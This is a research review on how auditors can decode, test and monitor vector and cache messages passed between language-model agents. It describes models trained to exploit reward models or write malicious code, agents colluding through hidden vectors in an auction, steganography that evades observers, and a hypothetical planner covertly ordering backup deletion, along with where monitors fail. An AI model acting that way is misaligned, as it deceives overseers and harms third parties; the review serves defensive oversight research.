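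This small part still accounted for most of what the model could report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vectors for two concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, and used one part or the other to swap the concepts inside the model. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders by the same amount.

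Information outside the J-space also affects what a model writes. Sonnet 4.5 correctly named the language of a Spanish passage, but it answered "French" after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. With the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right length, although no number for the length appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked for the number of characters, and it answered 46. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model without its J-space still interacts normally but loses its higher-order abilities.

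Some of the 90% of an activation that lies outside the J-space may still be describable. The lens covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. A trained verbaliser could also describe things the original model can't report. NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 with English descriptions, far more than the J-space's share of the variance.

An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the description mentions 70% of the activation's contents. The reconstructor is itself a language model, so it may be able to recompute much of the grammar and style of a Spanish news story from a description that mentions neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it, even though other methods could detect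 the trigger.

Intents may well lie in the small reportable part. The lens gave "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. If the J-space part varied independently of the rest, a description that captured everything except that part would still have an FVE of at least 0.9. The loss used to train NLAs is based on variance, so it does little to train the verbaliser to describe the part that an auditor most wants to read.

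What can be decoded from a message also depends on which layer it comes from. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model and switched to the next word in the last few layers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an outside commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also place the finding in a band of intermediate layers. Interlat sends last-layer states, so decoding them may reveal the sender's next few tokens but not the concepts it used to choose them.

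## Testing what the receiver uses

A decoder can read a message correctly even if the receiver ignores it. Suppose a planner's vector contains an order to delete the backups, but the receiving model would have deleted them anyway. An auditor who decodes the order learns something about the planner, but not whether the message made a difference. To find out, she can replace the message with another one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the receiver behaves differently.

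### Signalling and listening

This approach comes from research on emergent communication, in which small neural networks develop their own signals while learning a game. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signalling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. Researchers had often conflated the two, and most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

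Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games and found that some agents sent messages that predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. These signals were a by-product of the task and the design of the networks. If a probe finds a property in a message vector, that is likewise evidence of signalling, but it doesn't show that the receiver uses the property.

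Listening can also be hard to detect. Suppose the sender truthfully announces "left" or "right". In half of the games the receiver earns a reward for going the same way, and in the other half for going the opposite way. A perfect listener then goes left half the time after either word, so over many games its actions look unrelated to the messages. Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication to avoid this problem. To measure it, researchers substitute each possible message within a single game and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. In this example, if both words are equally likely, the causal influence is one bit in every game, because the message fully determines the receiver's choice.

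*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls even positive listening "a relatively weak demand", since a receiver meets the definition if a single message changes its behaviour at all. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a drop in success after researchers remove a channel is weak evidence that the agents were communicating, because the channel's extra capacity may have helped them learn without carrying any communication.

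An auditor can try every message when there are only a few symbols, but a message vector has far too many possible values to try them all. She has to choose a few vectors to substitute for the original, and what she can conclude depends on which ones she chooses.

### Four messages for one question

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this idea to LatentMAS, the system in which copies of one model pass on their KV caches. They ran the receiver on each test question in four settings:

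- It got no message.
- It got the message that the sender had produced from this question.
- It got a message of similar length that the sender had produced from another question in the same test.
- It got a message that it had produced for itself from this question, using the same amount of computation.

The receiver's prompt, weights and sampling settings stayed the same. Write U for the receiver's accuracy in a setting and P for its next-token probabilities. Zhang and Emu compare probabilities by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. They define five measures:

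| Measure | What it tests | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Whether the message M contains a chosen fact X about the sender | I(M; X) |
| Positive listening | Whether getting a message changes the receiver's predictions | Average JS(P_this, P_none) |
| Causal influence of communication | Whether the predictions depend on which question the message came from | Average JS(P_this, P_other) |
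| Content-attributable gain | Whether the right message gives higher accuracy than another question's | U_this − U_other |
| Self-substitution gap | Whether the sender's message gives higher accuracy than the receiver's own | U_this − U_self |

I(M; X) is the mutual information between M and X, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Zhang and Emu mainly set X to whether the sender's own answer was correct. They explain how to estimate I(M; X) but report no value for it. Their results therefore concern whether the receiver used the messages, and can't show whether the messages contained information it didn't use.

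### Splitting the effect of a message

The overall effect of a message on accuracy is the sum of two parts:

U_this − U_none = (U_other − U_none) + (U_this − U_other)

The first bracketed term is the effect of getting a message about a different question. The second is the content-attributable gain, the difference the right content makes.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.00 percentage point overall. It would be easy to conclude that the receiver hardly used them. But the split is

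−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

For example, a receiver that scored 90% alone would score 83.83% with another problem's message and 89% with the right one. The receiver was using the message's content, but the gain from the right content was slightly smaller than the harm from getting a message at all.

| Test | Model | Questions (runs) | Overall effect | Another question's message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
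| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 100 (3) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 60 (2) | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Qwen3-4B | 80 (2) | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Qwen3-8B | 40 (2) | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 60 (1) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | 40 (1) | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

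These samples are small. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the 95% confidence intervals of both parts exclude zero. Both parts change sign with the larger model, but Zhang and Emu claim this only for the point estimates. On MATH-500, the smaller model's gain of 6.67 points from the right content is a net four questions out of 60, with an interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points. The interval for the larger model includes zero, as do the ARC-Challenge intervals. On the two mathematics tests, no interval for the content-attributable gain or self-substitution gap is narrow enough to show that the effect is negligible, which Zhang and Emu define as within one point of zero.

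Most of the self-substitution gap can come from effects of the sender's message that have nothing to do with the question. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, accuracy was 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with the receiver's own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). It was also 10.00 points higher than with no message, so the receiver's own message made no net difference. Even a sender's message about a different problem raised accuracy by 8.13 points, which is most of the gain. On GSM8K with the smaller model, the receiver's own message did about as well as the sender's.

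Changes in the receiver's probabilities also predicted its accuracy poorly. Some messages strongly changed the probabilities for the receiver's first output token without improving its answers, and on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where those probabilities barely changed.

### Facts that only the sender knows

When a receiver can solve a problem alone, testing it on that problem can't show whether the channel is useless or just not needed. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, therefore added questions that the receiver could not answer without the sender.

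In these, the sender reads four lines that pair made-up names with made-up signal words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver gets one of the signal words and has to choose the matching name from four options. Cheng and colleagues generated new pairs for every question, so neither model could know them from training. They then swapped the LatentMAS cache for several others. These are the average accuracies for Qwen3-8B, where MedQA is a set of medical exam questions:

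| Cache given to the receiver | Private facts | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 93.7% | 75.2% |
| Another question's | 11% | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| One from a similar list without the needed fact | 24% | not possible | not possible |
| All zeros | 2% | 93.0% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread | not run | 0.1% | 0% |
| None | not run | 93.0% | 64.2% |

The receiver used the private facts when it needed them. With a cache from another question, it gave the answer that would have been right for that question's list about 64% of the time, compared with 21–23% when the cache came from a list without the needed fact. The results were similar for four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B got only about 85% right with the correct cache.

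When the receiver could solve the problem alone, it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions five times each. For Qwen models of three sizes, they ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points in either direction, which is the average gain over text claimed for LatentMAS. The only clear benefit was 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu estimated a benefit of 5.17 points there, but from a fifth as many questions.

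The MedQA results show how a large effect can have little to do with the question. The right cache beat a cache of zeros by 14.7 points:

14.68 = 3.68 + 10.60 + 0.40

Compared with no cache, a cache of zeros lowered the score by 3.68 points, a cache from any medical question raised it by 10.60, and the cache from the right question raised it by only 0.40 more. Part of the 10.60-point gain was just formatting. Without a cache, the receiver failed to give a readable answer 554 times in 2,500, compared with 34 with the right cache.

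The private-facts test also gave different results for Cache-to-Cache, which translates one model's cache for another, and KVComm, which sends the caches of selected layers. With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver got 23.0% right with the correct cache and 22.7% with another question's. With KVComm, it got 31.6% right with the correct cache and 22.6% with another question's. Cache-to-Cache normally gives both models the same question, so the test is unusual for it, and Cheng and colleagues tried only one released pairing of models. But an auditor who used a verbaliser on that pairing's messages might read private facts that the receiver couldn't use.

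In a LatentMAS setting that keeps only the newest latent steps and discards the cached prompts, accuracy on the private facts fell from 100% to about 3.5%. The facts may therefore have travelled in the prompt part of the cache, where an auditor can look up the text instead of decoding it. Cheng and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because the receiver also stopped producing readable answers in most cases.

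### Tests on trained messages

LatentMAS doesn't train its receivers to use messages, but Interlat does. Du and colleagues included a training term that rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. Without this term, success on familiar household tasks fell from 70% to 59%, below the 62% the full system achieved with no message.

Their results can be split the same way. For a 7-billion-parameter receiver on familiar tasks, the overall effect is +8.34 points, made up of −0.71 from another task's message and +9.05 from the right one. On unfamiliar tasks, it is +3.23, made up of −0.25 and +3.48. Almost all the benefit comes from the right message, as expected for a receiver trained this way.

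Du and colleagues also replaced each message with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance (the pattern in which the numbers vary together). On familiar tasks, the receiver succeeded 65.7% of the time with the random vectors and 70.5% with the real messages. On unfamiliar tasks, the rates were 64.9% and 65.4%. The small gap on unfamiliar tasks seems to weaken the claim that the receiver relies on the finer structure of the message, but the random vectors may still carry information about the task, because their mean and covariance come from the original message.

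*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing what a message meant. Diffusion language models start with masked text and revise it over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Each message in the study was four vectors of 128 numbers, which a small trained network carried from one model to the other.

In their simplest task, two agents held different parts of a chain of facts. The receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another question. The researchers then changed a fact that the sender had read and had it produce a new message, while keeping the receiver's own input the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%.

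In a harder task with a 7-billion-parameter model, one agent knew which of ten codes it needed and the other had the list of codes. The first had to send a request and the second a reply. With the right messages, accuracy was 100%, and when the researchers changed an entry in the list, the receiver gave the new code every time. The experiment showed that the vectors conveyed the code from the list, although nobody had translated them.

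The third task used real science questions and gave each agent a supporting fact. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. Gazzaev and colleagues argue that messages couldn't lower accuracy this much if they only gave the receiver extra computation. That seems right, but the drop doesn't show that the messages carried the supporting facts. The encoder had been trained partly to preserve the correct answer's label, and the replacement messages came from questions with a different label. They may therefore have lowered accuracy by passing on the wrong label.

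The trained networks were also specific to each task, and reusing them on other tasks gave no detectable benefit. These experiments are therefore evidence about deliberately built channels, and don't show that models develop such messages by themselves.

The four studies chose their controls differently:

| Control | Zhang and Emu | Cheng and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Gazzaev and colleagues |
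|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong message comes from | Same test, similar length | Same batch of questions | Another task | A question with a different answer where possible |
| Receiver's own message | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All zeros | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random numbers with matched statistics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts only the sender has | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Cheng and colleagues' wrong messages give the cleanest comparison, because both conditions use the same set of caches and differ only in how they pair caches with questions. A message from another task may also differ in length or style, so some of Interlat's nine points may come from the receiver being unfamiliar with that kind of message.

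A wrong message isn't a neutral baseline, though, because it can mislead the receiver. In the private-facts test, the right cache beat another question's cache by 89 points but beat a cache without the needed fact by only 76. The other 13 points came from wrong facts misleading the receiver. Similarly, some of the 6.17 points Qwen3-4B lost on GSM8K with another problem's message may come from reading about the wrong problem rather than from lacking the right message.

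### Replacements outside the normal range

A replacement can also change the receiver's behaviour because it is unlike the receiver's usual inputs. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 79% on GSM8K with the right cache, 80% with another problem's cache, and 1% with a cache of zeros. An auditor who compared only the right cache with the zeros might wrongly attribute the 78-point drop to the loss of the message's content.

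*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many methods of changing a model's activations push them outside the range that normal inputs produce. This can be harmless if the model's later layers don't respond to the difference, but it can mislead researchers if the change triggers a mechanism that the model never uses on normal inputs.

One practical check measures how far a replacement a lies from normal activations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

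D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if normal activations vary little in that direction. Suppose one number usually varies by 10 and another, independently, by 1. A deviation of 5 gives D = 0.5 in the first but D = 5 in the second. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers in training, flags replacements with D above 2 by default. An auditor would need a higher threshold for vectors with many dimensions, because the average of D² for normal activations equals the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical D is about 64.

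A vector can pass this check and still make the receiver perform worse. Interlat's random vectors have the right mean and covariance, so they would usually pass. But a half-billion-parameter receiver given these vectors succeeded on familiar tasks only 45% of the time, compared with 50% with no message and 61% with the real one.

A replacement can produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work in which swapping part of an activation succeeded through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is. To test methods of detecting the problem, the paper modifies a real model by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so the misleading interventions are known in advance.

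An auditor's safest replacement is usually a message the same sender produced in a slightly different situation. Each message is normal by itself, but it may still be strange in combination with the receiver's prompt, because a receiver working on one problem rarely gets a cache about another.

### Testing a proposed reading

Suppose a verbaliser describes a planner's vector as an order to delete the backups because the disk is nearly full. The auditor can rerun the planner with plenty of disk space but otherwise the same instructions, then give the new vector to the same receiver. If the receiver now keeps the backups, that supports the verbaliser's description. If it still deletes them, either something other than disk space led the planner to order the deletion, or the receiver doesn't act on the part of the message about disk space. The auditor could also edit the verbaliser's description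 and rebuild a vector from it, but that vector is more likely to fall outside the normal range.

The auditor had to think of disk space before she could test it. Replacing the vector with an unrelated one would have shown that the message mattered, without suggesting why. Zhang and Emu propose a way to narrow the search, which is to start with another question's message and restore parts of the right one. If LD is the log-probability difference that measures the receiver's preference for the answer, the contribution of a part C is

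(LD with C restored − LD with the other message) / (LD with the right message − LD with the other message)

A value near 1 means that restoring C brings back nearly all of the effect. The auditor would then know which layers or positions to decode, but not what they mean.

Substitution also can't distinguish between two purposes, such as freeing disk space and preventing a recovery, if both make the receiver delete the backups. Swapping one planner's vector for the other's wouldn't change what the receiver does, even if the vectors differed.

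Most of these studies measured accuracy, which can rise while a receiver becomes less safe, as happened with Huzaifa and colleagues' trained link. An auditor concerned about the backups should therefore measure how often the receiver deletes them.

Averages can hide the messages she most wants to find. In a test of 500 questions, a difference of 2.8 points is 14 questions, so the effect of one harmful message would fall well within the range that Cheng and colleagues treat as equivalent to no effect. To catch it, she would have to run the substitution on that message. A monitor that scored every message's influence could help her choose which ones to test, but a routine order can influence the receiver as much as a harmful one.

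## Whether decoding is good enough for an audit

The accuracy a decoder needs depends on what the auditor wants from it. She might want a full translation of each message, an answer to one question about it, an alarm when something looks wrong, or a record to consult after an accident. A decoder too unreliable for translation may still be useful for answering a single question.

### What an audit can ask for

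| Request | Example | Accuracy needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | "Delete last month's backups, but not this month's" | Every claim right, including each "not" | The message and a decoder trained on that kind of message |
| One answer | Does the message order a deletion? | A known error rate for that question | The message and examples where the answer is known |
| Alarm | Someone should look at this message | Very few false alarms, if harmful messages are rare | Every message as it passes, and a stock of ordinary ones |
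| Record | What did the planner send before the backups disappeared? | An exact copy | Storage, both models and the receiver's context |

A full translation is the hardest to get right because every claim in it has to be correct. If a message contains ten claims and a decoder gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole translation is right only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the decoder would need to get each claim right about 99.5% of the time. That allows one error in 200 claims, and the verbalisers that researchers have tested invent details far more often.

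A single question is easier to answer, partly because the auditor can list the possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues' oracles were more accurate when they scored a list of candidates than when they wrote freely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes StateWitness, a tool that tests for deception by comparing a model's scores for two fixed answers. The auditor can decide how large the difference must be before she acts, but she still needs an error rate measured on messages like the ones she is auditing.

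An auditor can record a message when it is sent and wait for a better decoder, as long as she has enough information to replay it. Liu asks researchers to report the exact model version, the layers and token positions the vectors came from, and their numerical precision, and an auditor would need the same details. She would also need the whole exchange. In Gazzaev and colleagues' request-and-reply task, accuracy fell from 100% to 10.8% when the agents had only a single exchange at the end, so a record of only the last message would omit a step the answer depended on.

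Storing the caches could take a lot of space. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) gives dimensions for Qwen3-4B's cache that come to about 147 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. A million messages of 1,000 tokens each would take up about 147 terabytes. The operator could save space by keeping only the sender's inputs and rerunning the sender later. But if someone had tampered with the original cache, the rerun would produce a clean one, and the evidence of tampering would be lost.

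### Why a verbaliser might fail on messages

Searches of research preprints up to October 2026 found no study that runs a verbaliser on messages between language models, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest results are the translated vectors from the driving game and LCGuard's use of a small decoder to recover private inputs from caches. There are several reasons to doubt that a verbaliser trained on ordinary activations would work on messages without further training.

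One problem is that the message may no longer be an ordinary activation. Du and colleagues' adapter changes the sender's hidden states, and in *LatCom* (2026), as in LatentMAS, the sender multiplies them by a matrix. A verbaliser trained on the original hidden states would receive the changed ones instead. An auditor who has the matrix may be able to undo the multiplication. She could also ask the operator to record the original states. A trained network with several layers may be impossible to undo, so recording the vector before it enters the adapter is safer.

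A message may also come from a layer that the decoder wasn't made for. The prompt for Karvonen and colleagues' oracles includes the number of the layer the activations came from, and Bersia and Gaintseva used layer 18 in all their experiments. The public version of another verbaliser, Oracle Lens, takes activations entering block 45 of Qwen3.6-27B, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that similar releases use other layers. Interlat's messages come from the last layer, which suits none of these methods.

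KV caches are a worse fit because they contain keys and values from every layer and position. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) tested how much a reader can recover from part of a cache. One copy of a model processed a description of some boxes and an operation such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". A second copy, with access to the cache for the operation but not for the description, then had to say what was in a box. It recovered at most 6% of the contents without training and 75–100% with training, so the cache contained information that an untrained copy of the same model mostly couldn't extract.

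Part of the cache acted as a pointer to the visible description. When Wu and Shomali moved the entries for an operation from one run to another, the model looked up a different part of the description, even when the boxes had the same contents in both runs. An auditor can't translate such an entry into a statement about the boxes, because its effect depends on what else is in the receiver's context.

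The sender may also differ from the model that the verbaliser was built for, and even a small difference might make the verbaliser fail. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) did not study verbalisers, but it found that a small difference could make a trained bridge between caches fail. A bridge trained on the receiver's own cache still worked on another model's cache when the two caches had a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but it did no better than its control when the similarity was 0.9933.

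However, a verbaliser probably doesn't have to be a copy of the sender, though it does have to learn the sender's vectors. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small Qwen3-4B model learned to turn activations from larger models into text, and a separate model answered questions from that text alone. This approach did better than verbalisers built from the larger models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also mentions a proposal for one shared decoder with a small adapter for each model under study.

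An auditor could train a verbaliser on the messages themselves, with the sender's instructions as the correct answers, as in LatentQA. But most systems have only a few roles and tasks, so the training data would be narrow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a verbaliser trained on narrow data may memorise superficial links between activations and descriptions. A natural language autoencoder would not need correct answers, but its warm start needs source texts, which latent steps lack.

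Cheng and colleagues' private facts would make a good first test, because the right answer is known and the receiver is known to use it. If a verbaliser couldn't extract a made-up name from a cache in this test, there would be little reason to trust its account of a planner's motives.

### An alarm without a translation

*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that flags messages without translating them, using a simulated auction in which some language models colluded to keep the price down. One bidder could pass another a hidden state that didn't appear in the public log. The researchers supplied the collusive vector and told the receiver to expect a private message, so the models didn't invent the scheme themselves. In three of the four model families, the scheme cut the seller's revenue by 11 to 12 credits and raised the share of low bids by 56 to 63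 percentage points. In the fourth, revenue hardly changed.

The monitor learns what ordinary messages look like and needs no examples of attacks. It gives each message three scores:

- **Unusualness.** How far the numbers in the message vectors lie from their averages in ordinary messages, relative to their usual spread.
- **Influence.** How much the message changes the receiver's probabilities for its possible bids.
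- **Features.** Whether a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary messages rebuilds the vector badly, or finds features that are rare or new.

The influence score does most of the work in some of the tests. Let p be the receiver's probabilities for each bid a when it gets the suspect message, and q its probabilities in a matched control run. The score is

max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5 · KL(p ‖ q)

The first part is the drop in the average bid, or zero if the bid rises. The second part counts any change in the probabilities. For actions that aren't numbers, Kaur and colleagues suggest replacing the first part with the probability of harmful actions.

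Suppose a receiver would delete the backups with probability 0.1 in the control run and 0.6 after the planner's message. If the first part of the score is the increase in that probability, the score is 0.5 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.25. If the message instead lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the first part is zero, but the second still gives 5 × 0.55 = 2.75. A message that makes deletion less likely can also get a high score, so the auditor would know that the message mattered but would have to check the direction separately.

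Kaur and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| Score | Sender and receiver from one family | From different families |
|---|---|---|
| Unusualness only | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Influence only | 0.814 | 0.734 |
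| Features only | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three combined in a sum | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| All three as successive gates | 0.993 | 0.854 |

With gates, a message's influence counts only if the message exceeds the threshold for unusualness, and its features count only if it also exceeds the threshold for influence. The 0.993 is an average over model families, and the 0.854 is an average over pairs of families. Both are impressive for a monitor that does not interpret messages, but they overstate how well it would do in practice.

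The positive cases included collusion in plain text, where the sender's vector was ordinary, so the two averages don't measure how well the monitor detects collusion through vectors. A separate test with 25 to 100 bidders counted only collusion through vectors as positive. The AUROC was between 0.917 and 1, but the test used one small model and few cases, with only eight rows of data in the smallest setting. Influence alone scored 1 in every setting, while unusualness scored 0.5 to 0.667.

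To compute the influence score, an auditor needs the results of the matched control run at the time of the test. In the experiment, the researchers had already run the same auction with the message blocked or replaced by an ordinary one. A real auditor would have to pause the receiver and run it again for each message she wanted to check, which would use up some of the time that latent communication saves. She would also need access to the receiver's internals. Kaur and colleagues assume that the auditor is the platform hosting the agents, but they point out that a platform may have no such access to agents that other companies run.

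The auditor can't tell what a message means from the feature score either, because nobody has labelled the features. Kaur and colleagues call the score support for interpretation and don't offer it as a detector.

### A hundred harmful messages in a million

An alarm also has to cope with the rarity of what it is looking for. As an illustration, with made-up numbers, suppose a system sends a million messages and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest:

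true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

Only about one in 556 alarms is real. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

Kaur and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. They set each threshold so that 5% of ordinary messages would exceed it, but a message has to pass all three gates to raise the strongest alarm, so the final rate may be well below 5%. AUROC gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If the AUROC of 0.993 held in this illustration, a harmful message would on average rank below about 7,000 harmless ones. At 0.854, it would rank below about 146,000.

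An imperfect verbaliser might be useful as a second check. Suppose the auditor uses it to test whether each flagged message contains a destructive order, and it also catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That would leave 81 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones. This optimistically assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, when a strange but harmless vector could easily cause errors in both.

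How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system responds. No team of people will investigate 50,000 messages, but the system could discard each flagged vector and ask the sender to write its message as text. Liu recommends that latent systems keep such a fallback. Text took roughly four times as long in the LatentMAS comparison, and at that rate, repeating 5% of messages in text would make communication about 20% slower overall. That seems like a delay an operator might accept, but the sender could write something harmless instead, and the ten harmful messages that the monitor missed would still get through.

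Kaur and colleagues tested a different response. They reran the suspect agents with neutral instructions and used the new messages and bids, which reduced low bidding by 47.3 points. The bids returned exactly to normal, but only because the researchers had defined normal by those same neutral runs. When they could only add instructions to the colluding agents' prompts, low bidding fell by just 2 points.

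An auditor who keeps records can judge senders as well as single messages. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest sender would set off about five alarms in every 100 messages, so a sender that set off fifteen would stand out. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) studies a monitor that can only watch, and calculates roughly how many messages it needs to detect a sender that chooses its messages to reveal private information. The monitor needs more messages when each one differs less from an honest message. Keeping records is little help against a planner that sends only one destructive order.

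### Measuring what an outsider misses

An auditor could also measure how much of a message's usefulness she misses. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, developed such a measure for text. Steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, is normally hard to detect because the auditor would need to know what innocent messages look like. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much the message helps two readers, the receiver and a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

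For each reader, the usable information I is the reader's score on a chosen task with the message minus its score without it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two:

gap = I(receiver) − I(observer)

normalised gap = 1 − I(observer) / I(receiver)

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy on a task from 50% to 90%, and the observer's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points, and the normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, so the observer misses three-quarters of the message's value for that task.

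In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of coin flips while using codewords for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 for an observer that knew none of the codewords, 0.29 for one that knew half of them, and about zero for a copy of the receiver. When the observer had more time to reason, it sometimes worked out the code, which reduced the gap. The choice of observer can also distort the measure. A weaker model sometimes gained more from a readable message than the receiver did, which made the gap negative.

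The gap also depends on the question. A simple cipher that scrambled letters but not digits made almost no difference to an observer solving mathematics problems, but it hid nearly everything from an observer looking for remarks about being tested. An auditor who had measured a small gap on one question could still face a large one on another.

A gap of zero also doesn't mean a message is harmless. In another test, a model summarised loan applications and learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. It didn't mention nationality, but any reader could infer it from the tone. The summaries were discriminatory, yet there was no positive gap because the observer understood them as well as the receiver did.

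All of these tests used text, and the model that wrote each text was also its receiver. Anwar and colleagues note that the definition applies equally to separate senders and receivers. For vectors, the observer could be a trusted model that gets a verbaliser's description in place of the vector. The gap would then measure how much useful information the description loses, and the auditor wouldn't need to know the correct translation.

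In the driving game, agents using their own vectors beat guessing by 35 points, and the stand-in for a human using the translations beat it by 7. A rough estimate of the normalised gap is therefore 1 − 7/35 = 0.8. The two listeners were different programs, so part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from the translation.

Nobody in that game was trying to hide anything. A large gap is suspicious in text, since most text is equally useful to any competent reader, but we should expect one with vectors because an outsider normally can't use them at all. For latent communication, the gap therefore measures how good the decoding is and can't serve as a test for concealment.

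The test also works only if the auditor can intercept the message, replay it to both readers, let them act on it without real consequences, and see the effects before the test ends. For example, a test that ended today would show no gap for a vector that made the receiver delete the backups next month.

### Keeping part of the message in text

Operators can avoid some of the need for decoding by requiring text where it matters most. One example is HyLaT, in which each agent adds a written conclusion to its vectors. Mou and colleagues compared it with versions of the model trained on the same data to use only text or, until the last round, only vectors. These are averages over eight sets of questions:

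| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 |
| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 |
| Vectors until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 |

The text conclusions add only about 15 tokens and three-quarters of a second per question compared with vectors alone, and accuracy is slightly higher. These experiments used a one-billion-parameter model and short debates, so these figures may differ in larger systems.

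The auditor can read each agent's conclusion, but she can't tell from it whether the vectors match. A planner could write "keep the backups" next to a vector that makes the receiver delete them. She can test for this by giving the receiver the text without the vector. If it deletes the backups only when she adds the vector, the vector contains something that the text doesn't. This requires another run of the receiver, like Kaur and colleagues' control runs and Zhang and Emu's replacements, but she doesn't have to decode anything.

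A weaker rule is to require only final decisions to be in text. Many systems already do this, since a model that deletes files usually has to write a command. An operator can block the command or ask a person to approve it, whatever the vectors contained. This protects the backups better than any decoder described so far. But it leaves the reasons hidden, and some harms don't appear in any single decision. Every bid in Kaur and colleagues' auction was public, but someone who saw only the bids would have noticed low prices and had no evidence of an agreement.

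### What integrity marks can establish

The text and the vector also have to stay together. Liu recommends binding them with a cryptographic record that covers the visible text, the sender's identity, the session and a digest of the vector. The digest is a short code that changes if the vector does. Without this record, somebody could replace the vector and leave the text as it was. According to Beheshti and Xu, Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero showed in 2026 that an attacker could do this in a system that sent a short text and a full cache separately. A cryptographic check then accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 that had been changed after sending.

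Beheshti and Xu's own method, KVMARK, puts the mark inside the cache. The sender uses a secret key to choose some of the numbers in the cached keys and values, then adds a small amount to some and subtracts it from others. A verifier with the same secret key checks for the pattern. In a LatentMAS pipeline, the verifier recognised the mark in all 1,500 transfers with the right secret key and in none of them with a wrong one. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was about the same with and without the mark. When the secret key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 reused caches passed, so an attacker can't easily reuse an old cache.

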